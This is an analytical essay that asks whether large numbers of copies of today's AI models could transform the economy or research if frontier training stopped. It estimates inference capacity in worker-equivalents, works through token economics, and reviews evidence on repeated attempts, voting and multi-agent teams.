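# Whether many copies of today's AI could transform the economy or research without larger training runs

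## Fix the question: what stops, what continues and what counts as transformative

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write software and do much of the other work people do at a desk. Since about 2020, the companies that build these models have improved them largely through frontier scaling, which means training each new model with much more computing power than the last. If they stopped scaling, the existing models would keep getting cheaper to run and could work in very large numbers at once. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether that alone would transform the economy or the pace of research.

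In *The Overhang*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of management who writes about AI at work, judged that two models then new, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were good enough to have a "transformative impact in large sections of the economy". He calls the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them the capability overhang. In one of his examples, Fable 5.1 reconstructed Umberto Eco's library in Milan from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It identified about 5,000 of the books and gave each a place on shelves with room for 27,000. Mollick estimates that such projects would have taken people weeks. He also says that none of them happened on its own, because he chose them and knew enough to see where the AI went wrong.

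Others hold that present models lack something that extra copies cannot supply. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the missing piece is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job. His human editors became good by noticing many small things over months, whereas a model loses whatever it has learned about his taste when the session ends. The models he wrote about are now several generations old, so his examples are more dated than his argument.

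In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued, contrary to a premise many on both sides share, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He does expect the jobs of the future to be radically different. If he is right, how fast people and organisations adapt matters more than when frontier scaling stops.

### Training, inference and copies

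A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how it turns input into output. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts one token (about three quarters of an English word) after another across an enormous collection of text, and its weights are adjusted to reduce its errors. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen.

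Post-training comes next and adds skills, either by fine-tuning on examples of good work or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. According to Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. The harness is the software that connects a model to files, browsers and other tools. An agent is a model that uses such tools to take a series of actions to try to complete a task.

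Inference means running the trained model. It does not change the weights, so one model can work as many copies. A company pays for the training once, loads the file of weights onto as many chips as it can get, and runs many sessions side by side. A copy is one of those sessions, with its own instructions and documents, working independently of the others. Each additional copy needs chip time and electricity but no further training, whereas each new human accountant needs years of it. Because a session does not change the weights, a copy loses what it learned when the session ends unless someone saves it as text or trains the model on it, a drawback Patel complains about.

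### Three versions of the stall

People who ask what would happen if AI progress stopped have at least three different situations in mind.

In version (a), the weights are permanently frozen, but prices fall, harnesses improve and users become more skilled. This version is enough for Mollick's argument, because he used the models as sold and supplied the rest from his own knowledge and taste.

In version (b), nobody starts a larger training run, but developers keep post-training the models they have. Past progress suggests that this leaves room for large gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that pretraining differed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models,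 which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Version (b), however, is well defined only if post-training runs stay near their present size. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, and if developers may keep increasing the amount they use, they have in effect resumed frontier scaling. The gains of 2023 to 2025 also do not guarantee that a second round on the same foundation would bring as much.

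In version (c), no one develops new algorithms, but firms record how people do every kind of job and train models on the recordings. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the algorithms of the time could automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. Some of the infrastructure for this training already exists. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which AI models learn to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel.

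One experiment gives some idea of how far better data can improve a model without new algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. This is only indirect evidence for version (c), because the runs used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations, about a hundred-thousandth of what a model like DeepSeek-V3 took, and cleaner web text differs from recordings of people at work.

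Some apparent disagreements are smaller than they look because people are answering different versions of the question. Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if progress stalled, while Douglas expected nearly all such work to be automatable. But Patel was mostly criticizing models as released, and Douglas assumed a vast data-collection effort. They still disagree on substance, because Patel added that more data would change little without continual learning.

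None of the three versions allows a developer to train a new model from scratch with the same computing power and a better method. A real-world limit on the size of training runs would allow this, so it would be less restrictive than any of them.

### "Present" models keep changing

In May 2022, before today's models existed, a user of the forum LessWrong called AM asked readers to assume that progress had stopped that day. The post, *How much white collar work could be automated using existing ML models?* (AM, 2022), listed GPT-3, PaLM and Flamingo for text and Imagen and DALL-E 2 for images. AM also assumed that customers could fine-tune the models on their own data, that start-ups would have a few years to build convenient tools, and that competition would push prices down to a small multiple of the cost of computing. AM asked whether this would automate 1, 10 or 30 percent of office hours.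 AM guessed that the models of the previous two years might already have added several percentage points to world output, once their effects had worked through.

The two main answers differed along the lines drawn above. A user named Dagon expected a few percent over a few years, because he thought most of the value of office work lies in judgement and in knowing who vouches for a document. His answer does not mention further training. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the forecast *AI 2027*, thought AM had not gone far enough, and he reasoned from something close to version (c). He wrote that if a government had paid a million people to predict random internet text all day, GPT-3 would have taken all their jobs. He suggested that perhaps models were mediocre at real jobs mainly because nobody had trained them on those jobs at anything like the scale of their training on text prediction.

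Nobody could check who was right, because the halt never came. Firms that might have spent years fitting GPT-3 into their work got better models instead. Mollick's claim is hard to check for the same reason. He had made it before about earlier models. NAB Amplify quotes him as saying that even if development of the core models stopped at once, making them work better with tools and with industry would bring another ten years of disruptive change. He may have been right both times, but the models that existed then were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Any estimate therefore needs a date for the models it is about, which here is December 2026.

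### How much change counts

"Transformative" should mean change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but speakers use it loosely. Mollick attaches no growth rate to it. Patel measured it against the internet, which did not bring the rich economies as a group anywhere near double-digit growth. Two people may therefore be forecasting the same change when one expects more than the internet and the other expects less than an industrial revolution.

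Rich economies usually grow by about 2 percent a year, which doubles output in 35 years. A modest threshold for transformative growth is twice that rate. At 4 percent, output doubles in 18 years, and after a decade it is 21 percent above the old trend. Double-digit growth is a far higher threshold. At 10 percent a year, output doubles in about seven years, and after a decade it is more than twice the old trend. Research needs its own threshold, because discoveries can come faster for years before they show up in national accounts. That threshold should be research several times faster than before, so that a decade's worth of results arrives in two or three years.

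If a model is fixed, meaning that no larger training run will replace it, how quickly its gains arrive matters as much as how large they are. A fixed model provides a one-time increase in output. Once firms have used it everywhere it is profitable, growth falls back, unless the model has also sped up the research that leads to later improvements. A 21 percent gain spread over ten years raises growth to 4 percent for that decade. The same gain spread over thirty years raises growth to about 2.7 percent, which few people would call transformative.

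### Why scaling might stop, and whether it has

One reason to expect a slowdown is that each increase in computing power takes longer to build than the last. The research group Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years, and a new chip factory, which a $300 billion investment would require, takes four to five. Investors are also unlikely to commit all the money at once. They will probably fund a tenfold step and see what it earns before funding the next, so longer lead times delay each decision. OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year at the time of the estimate. If that trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI's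 correction for lead times moves the date to about 2035. The group forecasts slower growth in computing power, not a halt, and allows that the extra delay per step could be half as long or less.

Developers might also stop on purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would lead more or less to version (b). Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train.

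No stall is visible at present. The best evidence is the record that accompanied Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and so he measures the predictor. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Take a text the model has not seen, look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms:

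L = −(1/n) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower loss L is better, and e^(−L) is the typical probability the model gave to the right token. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Very large differences in ability accompanied these seemingly small steps. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, or probabilities of around 50 percent. If he is right, a stall now would mean going without them. Nobody knows what those capabilities would be. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would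 appear at which level of loss.

Loss has also started falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

How much this shows is open to dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) treats a mundane explanation as the default: OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. The gains from such a backlog would run out. The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz notes that the held-out text is small, that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text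 into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change dates from 2024, so it cannot by itself explain a turn in 2026. Even on gw's account, pretraining is improving quickly, and Kaplan's curve for Anthropic's models also slopes down, so the stall is still a hypothesis about the future.

### From copies to output

To judge that hypothesis one needs a chain of quantities. It begins with the number of copies the chips can run, best counted in worker-equivalents: one worker-equivalent is however many copies or tokens do what one person does in a working day, on tasks the model can do. Then come the amount of work that lies within the model's reach, the share of attempts that succeed, the amount of output people can check, and the share of the suitable work that sits in firms which have adopted the technology. Very roughly, the useful work done in a day is

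W = *p* × min(N, *a*E, C)

where N is the supply of worker-equivalents, E the suitable work in the economy in worker-days, *a* the share of it in firms that use AI, C the number of worker-days of AI output that people can check, and *p* the success rate. Where work needs no checking, C drops out. Where it does, C can be the tightest limit of all. If checking a day's output takes two hours, a person who does nothing else for eight hours keeps up with four worker-equivalents, and a fifth adds nothing. Cheaper inference raises N and leaves the other terms alone.

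The last link, from W to national output or the pace of research, depends on how much of what people want still requires tasks that no copy can do.

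## Count how many copies the existing chips can run

The supply of worker-equivalents, N, comes from a division. Take the tokens that the available chips can produce in a day, and divide by the tokens a model needs to do what one person does in a working day:

N = 86,400 × R ÷ T

Here R is the chips' output in tokens per second, 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and T is the number of tokens per working day. Nobody knows R or T to much better than a factor of ten. R is easier to estimate because chip makers publish specifications and the big buyers disclose roughly how much hardware they use. T depends partly on what one counts as a day's work.

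### OpenAI's chips in October 2025

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with GPT-5, its leading model at the time. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and it used about 44 percent of this, or 480,000 H100s, for inference. Epoch AI assumed that chips serving a model reach only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed, which gives around 10^25 arithmetic operations a day.

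Each token takes about two operations for every active parameter, meaning every weight the model uses for that token. GPT-5 probably has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures give a similar estimate. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Other companies' software that calls the model adds a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion.

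It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million people if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. The second conversion avoids this assumption by counting the tokens GPT-5 uses to finish a task. On METR's software tasks, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output would match 2.4 to 24 million workers.

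Combining the conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is wide largely because the number of tokens needed for a given amount of work varies with the task. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed conversion allows, but it needs several times more for software. The software-based rate is a better guide for agents because it comes from the kind of multi-step work they do. Either rate applies only to tasks the model can complete, so the estimate doesn't mean that AI could fill 7 million jobs.

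### Earlier counts

Some earlier estimates divided a stock of computing power by the power of a human brain, which is often put at 10^15 operations per second. By that method, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would run only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI describes this as 500 times below its own estimate, but that estimate is 7 million, which is only 70 times higher.) The result is lower because the method assumes each worker needs nearly 10^20 operations a day, while GPT-5 would need between 10^17 and 5 × 10^18 to complete a day's worth of METR's software tasks. The brain figure is also very uncertain. It would matter for a hypothetical machine that needed as much computation as a person, but for existing models the measured computation per token is better evidence.

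AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated the number of copies from memory bandwidth, which is how fast chips can move data in and out of memory. It projected that by the end of 2027, 6 percent of one company's computing power could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed. If speed converts fully into work, these copies would do the work of 50 million people.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from a personal blog, gives a much lower worldwide figure of 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, each producing 57.6 million output tokens a month. Over 20 working days that is 2.9 million tokens a day, well inside Epoch AI's software-based range, so the conversion from tokens to workers does not explain the low total. The total is low partly because one of the blog's three methods calculates how many such workers the industry's revenue of about $90 billion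 a year could pay for, which measures what customers were buying rather than what the chips could do.

### How a rack of chips produces tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) extends the count to the whole world and models the hardware instead of guessing at chip efficiency. It covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These Blackwell-generation chips work in racks of 72 and make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scores close to GPT-5 on the group's capabilities index.

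A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input at once (prefill) and stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so it doesn't have to process the text again. It then writes its output one token at a time (decode). Reading keeps the processors busy with arithmetic, while writing mostly keeps the memory busy, because for each new token the rack must move the model's trillion weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory to the processors, along with the cache of every session.

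Sessions can share the trip. Suppose that a rack serves B sessions at once (the batch size), and that each has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A batch then takes

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The left term is the time for arithmetic, and the right term is the time for moving data. The longer of the two determines the total time, because the processors can read one batch's input while the memory supplies the data for writing another batch's output. The 869 milliseconds is the time the rack takes to read the weights a thousand times, which it has to do however many sessions it serves.

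With 100 sessions, a batch takes 0.92 seconds and the rack writes 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 sessions, it takes 1.3 seconds and the rack writes 667,000. Nearly nine times as many copies need only about 40 percent more time, so each copy uses much less of the rack's time when many run together. Beyond 869 sessions, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more only slows every session down.

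A rack reaches that limit with fewer sessions when inputs are longer, because the arithmetic for relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the context length, the amount of text the model is working with in a session. At 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is 130 sessions.

Epoch AI then made two corrections. The first was for speculative decoding, which providers probably use. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The second was for the gap between real racks and their specifications. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs published by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis and found that the hardware achieved about 65 percent of its stated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of its stated memory bandwidth. After both corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack is about 400,000 tokens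 a second on short requests.

The table converts the world totals into worker-equivalents at the software-based rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day. For the longest requests, 500 million tokens a second comes to 43 trillion a day. Dividing by 8 million gives 5.4 million worker-equivalents, and dividing by 0.8 million gives 54 million.

| Input tokens per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Output tokens per day | Worker-equivalents |
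|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1,730 trillion | 0.2 to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 520 trillion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 43 trillion | 5 to 54 million |

The conversion is based on GPT-5, so it suits Kimi K2.6 reasonably well, but the copies are of a model at the level of August 2025. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and the same chips would run fewer copies of a larger model.

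### Why agents fall towards the low end

An agent sends its accumulated history back to the model each time it uses a tool, so its input grows while each new output stays short. The average request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of input, according to Epoch AI, and sessions can reach several hundred thousand. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while humans used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were earlier text being reread. Quartz (2026) cites a Stanford study in which agentic coding used 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary chat and reasoning about code. Long agent sessions now dominate commercial inference, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

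However, the bottom row of the table is too pessimistic for most agents. Epoch AI assumed that every request was a single exchange and that the model processed all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. In practice, the server keeps the cache between steps. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues collected for their benchmark, the model could take more than 95 percent of its input from the cache.

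Caching saves arithmetic, but the rack still has to hold the cache in memory and read it for every token it generates. Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 4 gigabytes per session at 128,000 tokens. If the racks in Epoch AI's model never processed text twice and spent all their usable memory bandwidth on reading caches, they would generate roughly 2 billion tokens a second, even without speculative decoding. That is four times the figure in the bottom row and corresponds to 22 to 216 million worker-equivalents. For agents with long histories, the Blackwell chips of 2025 could probably supply tens of millions of worker-equivalents, perhaps somewhat over a hundred million, rather than the billions in the top row.

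### Counts from the autumn of 2026

Li and Bye (2026) give a newer estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They project shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, from 2025 through 2027, calculate how many chips that memory allows, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of the group's reports, gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous sessions of a frontier model. Running day and night, these would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion sessions, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

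Most of that hardware does not exist yet. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, a little over a third of the three-year total will have shipped by the end of 2026, enough to run 12 to 61 million frontier sessions.

Counting hours also gives a generous estimate. A session that writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed users accept, produces 3 million tokens in 24 hours. That is between 0.4 and 4 worker-equivalents by the software-based conversion, compared with 4.2 by counting hours. The sessions possible at the end of 2026 would amount to between 5 million and 230 million worker-equivalents. This is close to the range for long-context agents on the 2025 chips, despite the extra year of chips, because the frontier models take more computing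 power to run. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same research group produced both counts and both results use the same token conversion.

The October 2025 figure for OpenAI alone also needs updating. By the end of that year, the company was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Scaling the 7 million copies in proportion gives 11 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year until then, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in OpenAI's spending on compute at threefold a year. If OpenAI's computing power grew three- to fourfold in 2026, it could now run 33 to 44 million copies of a model that takes as little compute to run as GPT-5.

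### How much ending training would free

If OpenAI stopped all training and experiments and used every chip for inference, the share of its fleet running inference would rise from 44 to 100 percent, a factor of 2.3. The gain would be smaller in a stall that let developers keep post-training their models. Anthropic might gain more than OpenAI, because most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

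The effect is smaller for the world as a whole. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI computing power in 2025. If all three divided their chips as OpenAI did, ending their training would free 11 to 17 percent of the world total. Google DeepMind and Meta also train frontier models, so a halt that covered them would free somewhat more. Other AI chips do work such as choosing which advertisements to show, and a halt to frontier training would not by itself switch those chips to office work.

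Inference capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, and about eight months of building at that rate would match OpenAI's one-time 2.3-fold gain. The number of copies after a stall therefore depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips. They might buy fewer, since some of today's investment is a bet on models that larger training runs would produce.

### Supply, demand and the price of a copy

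The growth figure of 3.4 comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 model, in which arithmetic speed grows 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It is close to the 3.3-fold annual growth in total computing capacity since 2022 that Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Capacity for agents may be growing faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that it rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold.

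Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, judging by Google's token counts and an estimate for all providers from the newsletter Exponential View. The total reached about 5 billion tokens a second by spring 2026. Most were input tokens, so the Blackwell chips could have handled the load at short and medium context lengths.

That could change quickly if more people used AI as much as the heaviest users do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, or between 0.125 and 1.25 worker-equivalents. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at one of these two rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Long-context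 capacity of 500 million tokens a second could not meet the upper half of that range, and capacity would be tight even with good caching. Epoch AI calls all these proxies imperfect, partly because nobody knows how many of the tokens come from small models.

A chip shortage raises the price of a copy and changes who gets one, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies, because the chips run at full capacity either way. Epoch AI expects large models to go to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

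Token prices have plenty of room to rise. In October 2025, an hour's worth of software work cost $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. Buyers who were sure of the result could therefore pay between 5 and 100 times as much for tokens before an engineer became cheaper. In lower-paid work, people would become cheaper much sooner, so a long shortage would confine copies to well-paid occupations.

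Price trends from the years of rapid progress are a poor guide to what a fixed model will cost. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that Epoch AI lists. Part of that fall came from newly trained small models that matched older large ones. A fixed model gets cheaper only through better chips and serving software, which is slower.

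A stall would also slow demand growth, because some of the tenfold increase comes from improvements that made models useful for new kinds of work. Chips already on order would keep arriving, and the shortage could turn into a surplus. Li and Bye call this the main uncertainty in their forecast. Selling the output of only a fifth of the computing power they project, at current prices, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell that much output for $1 trillion, the developers would have to cut prices by 60 to 80 percent.

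## Work out what extra copies add on a single problem

If a firm has a thousand invoices to check, a thousand copies can take one each, and doubling the copies doubles the number they can check. But on a single hard problem, such as finding a fault in a large program, a thousand copies may or may not succeed where one has failed. If they also fail, the firm has to wait for a stronger model.

### Repeated attempts

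The simplest way to use many copies on one problem is to let each of them try it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that they all fail. With *p* at 1 percent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of success. With *p* at 0.1 percent, 300 attempts give only 26 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95. With *p* at zero, the chance stays at zero however many copies try.

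*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this works with the models of the time by measuring coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults reported in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per fault and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system fixed 43 percent. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7 percent and cost $51.

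The gain was still much smaller than the formula gives for the average success rate. If each attempt had had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing any given fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. But the average combines faults the model nearly always fixes with faults it almost never fixes, and extra attempts rarely fix the latter. All copies have the same weights, so they all lack the same knowledge. A run of failures is therefore evidence that *p* is low for that problem and that the next attempt will fail too.

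The effect was stronger in weaker models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of a set of programming-contest problems on the first attempt. With 10,000 attempts per problem it solved 7.1 percent, rather than the 86 percent expected if every problem had the same chance of being solved on each attempt. The Pythia models, which were trained on less code, solved none in 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage *c* often roughly follows the curve

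ln *c* ≈ *a* × *k*^*b*

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. A curve of this form through the two DeepSeek results reaches about 70 percent at 2,500 attempts, so ten times as many copies would add only 14 percentage points. The percentages are out of date because today's models are far stronger. The flattening probably isn't, since the problems at the edge of any model's ability vary in difficulty.

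### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user needs to know which one. For software, a computer can run tests on each attempt, and for formal proofs it can check every step. Ordinary mathematics questions usually have no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. On one set of mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. With the selection method that improved most, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

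Voting finds the model's most common answer, so once there are enough votes to identify that answer, more copies add nothing. If a model gives the correct answer 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, the correct answer sometimes wins a small vote by luck, but with 10,000 votes the wrong one wins almost every time.

Newer experiments show the same pattern. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tests identical agents voting on answers, across seven tasks and three base models. Accuracy rose with the first few agents, then the gain from each additional one fell towards zero. Mixing different models might delay the plateau because their mistakes partly differ, and firms would still have several frontier models to mix if larger training runs stopped.

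In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord's main objection to relying on more inference is that its cost rises very fast. He also thinks the extra inference helps mostly with abilities that a computer can verify, though he sees this limit as stronger for reinforcement learning. Without an automatic check, people have to read the attempts, and reading 300 of them to find one good answer may take longer than doing the work themselves.

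### Trading training for copies

Repeated attempts are one of several ways to spend less on training a model and more on running it. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to work out what a company gets from more chips, given that it pays for training only once. Let T be the computing power spent on training and I the computing power spent on inference. The argument makes two assumptions:

- With training fixed, twice as much inference produces twice as much output.
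- A developer can cut training by a factor *x* and keep output the same by raising inference by a factor *x*^*c*.

If one cuts training all the way to one unit, so that *x* = T, the second assumption makes output the same as that of a one-unit model with I × T^*c* of inference. By the first assumption, output is then proportional to that amount:

output ∝ I × T^*c*

Epoch AI estimates that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both training and inference quadruples output, but doubling inference alone only doubles it, so the increasing returns disappear if training runs stop growing.

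With training frozen, output would rise 3.4-fold a year, in line with inference capacity. If the computing power behind the best model grew at the same rate, output would rise almost 12-fold a year with *c* at 1, or about sixfold with *c* at one half. With *c* at 1, though, a tenfold larger training run would raise output only as much as running ten times as many copies. At the present rate of building, chip purchases could therefore make up for one missed tenfold increase in training compute in a little under two years.

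That is probably too optimistic for hard problems. Epoch AI says that the trade-off usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, after which more of one kind of computing power can't make up for less of the other. The Pythia results are an example, since extra copies don't help a model that has no chance of solving the problem. The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same as output grows. Doubling the copies doubles output only if the extra copies have separate work to do, as with the invoices, whereas copies that share one problem have to divide it between them.

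### Dividing a problem among agents

Extra copies can help much more when they attempt a problem one step at a time than when each attempts the whole problem. Suppose a task has ten steps and a copy gets each step right 60 percent of the time. One copy has a 0.6 percent chance of getting the whole task right, and five full attempts raise the chance of at least one success to only 3 percent. But if someone can check each step, and five copies try it before the work moves on, the chance of getting all ten steps right is 90 percent. Both methods use at most 50 step-attempts.

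*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3 8B, a small model, working alone correctly answered 80 percent of questions that required two linked reasoning steps and none that required four. Teams of agents stayed between 60 and 100 percent across that range. But weaker models gained less, and the paper concludes that teams can't create reasoning ability that the underlying model lacks. Dividing a task among agents helps when the model can do each part but fails to combine them.

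A team of agents can also sometimes replace a larger model. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent on GAIA, a test of questions that require tools such as web search. Most of the gain came from letting the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, reason at length before acting, while letting the other agents do so added little.

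The drawback is that agents have to tell each other what they have found, and a message leaves out most of what its sender knows. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the net effect in 260 configurations, using nine models up to the level of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and pooled their results, agents that debated, agents under an orchestrator, and agents that combined debate with orchestration. All had the same tools and prompts, and each team shared the same total number of reasoning rounds as the single agent had.

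| Benchmark | Type of work | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Junior analyst's tasks | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
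| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to one agent's success rate, so +81 percent in finance means a rise from 35 to 63 percent. The average effect across all the benchmarks and kinds of team was almost zero (−0.3 percent).

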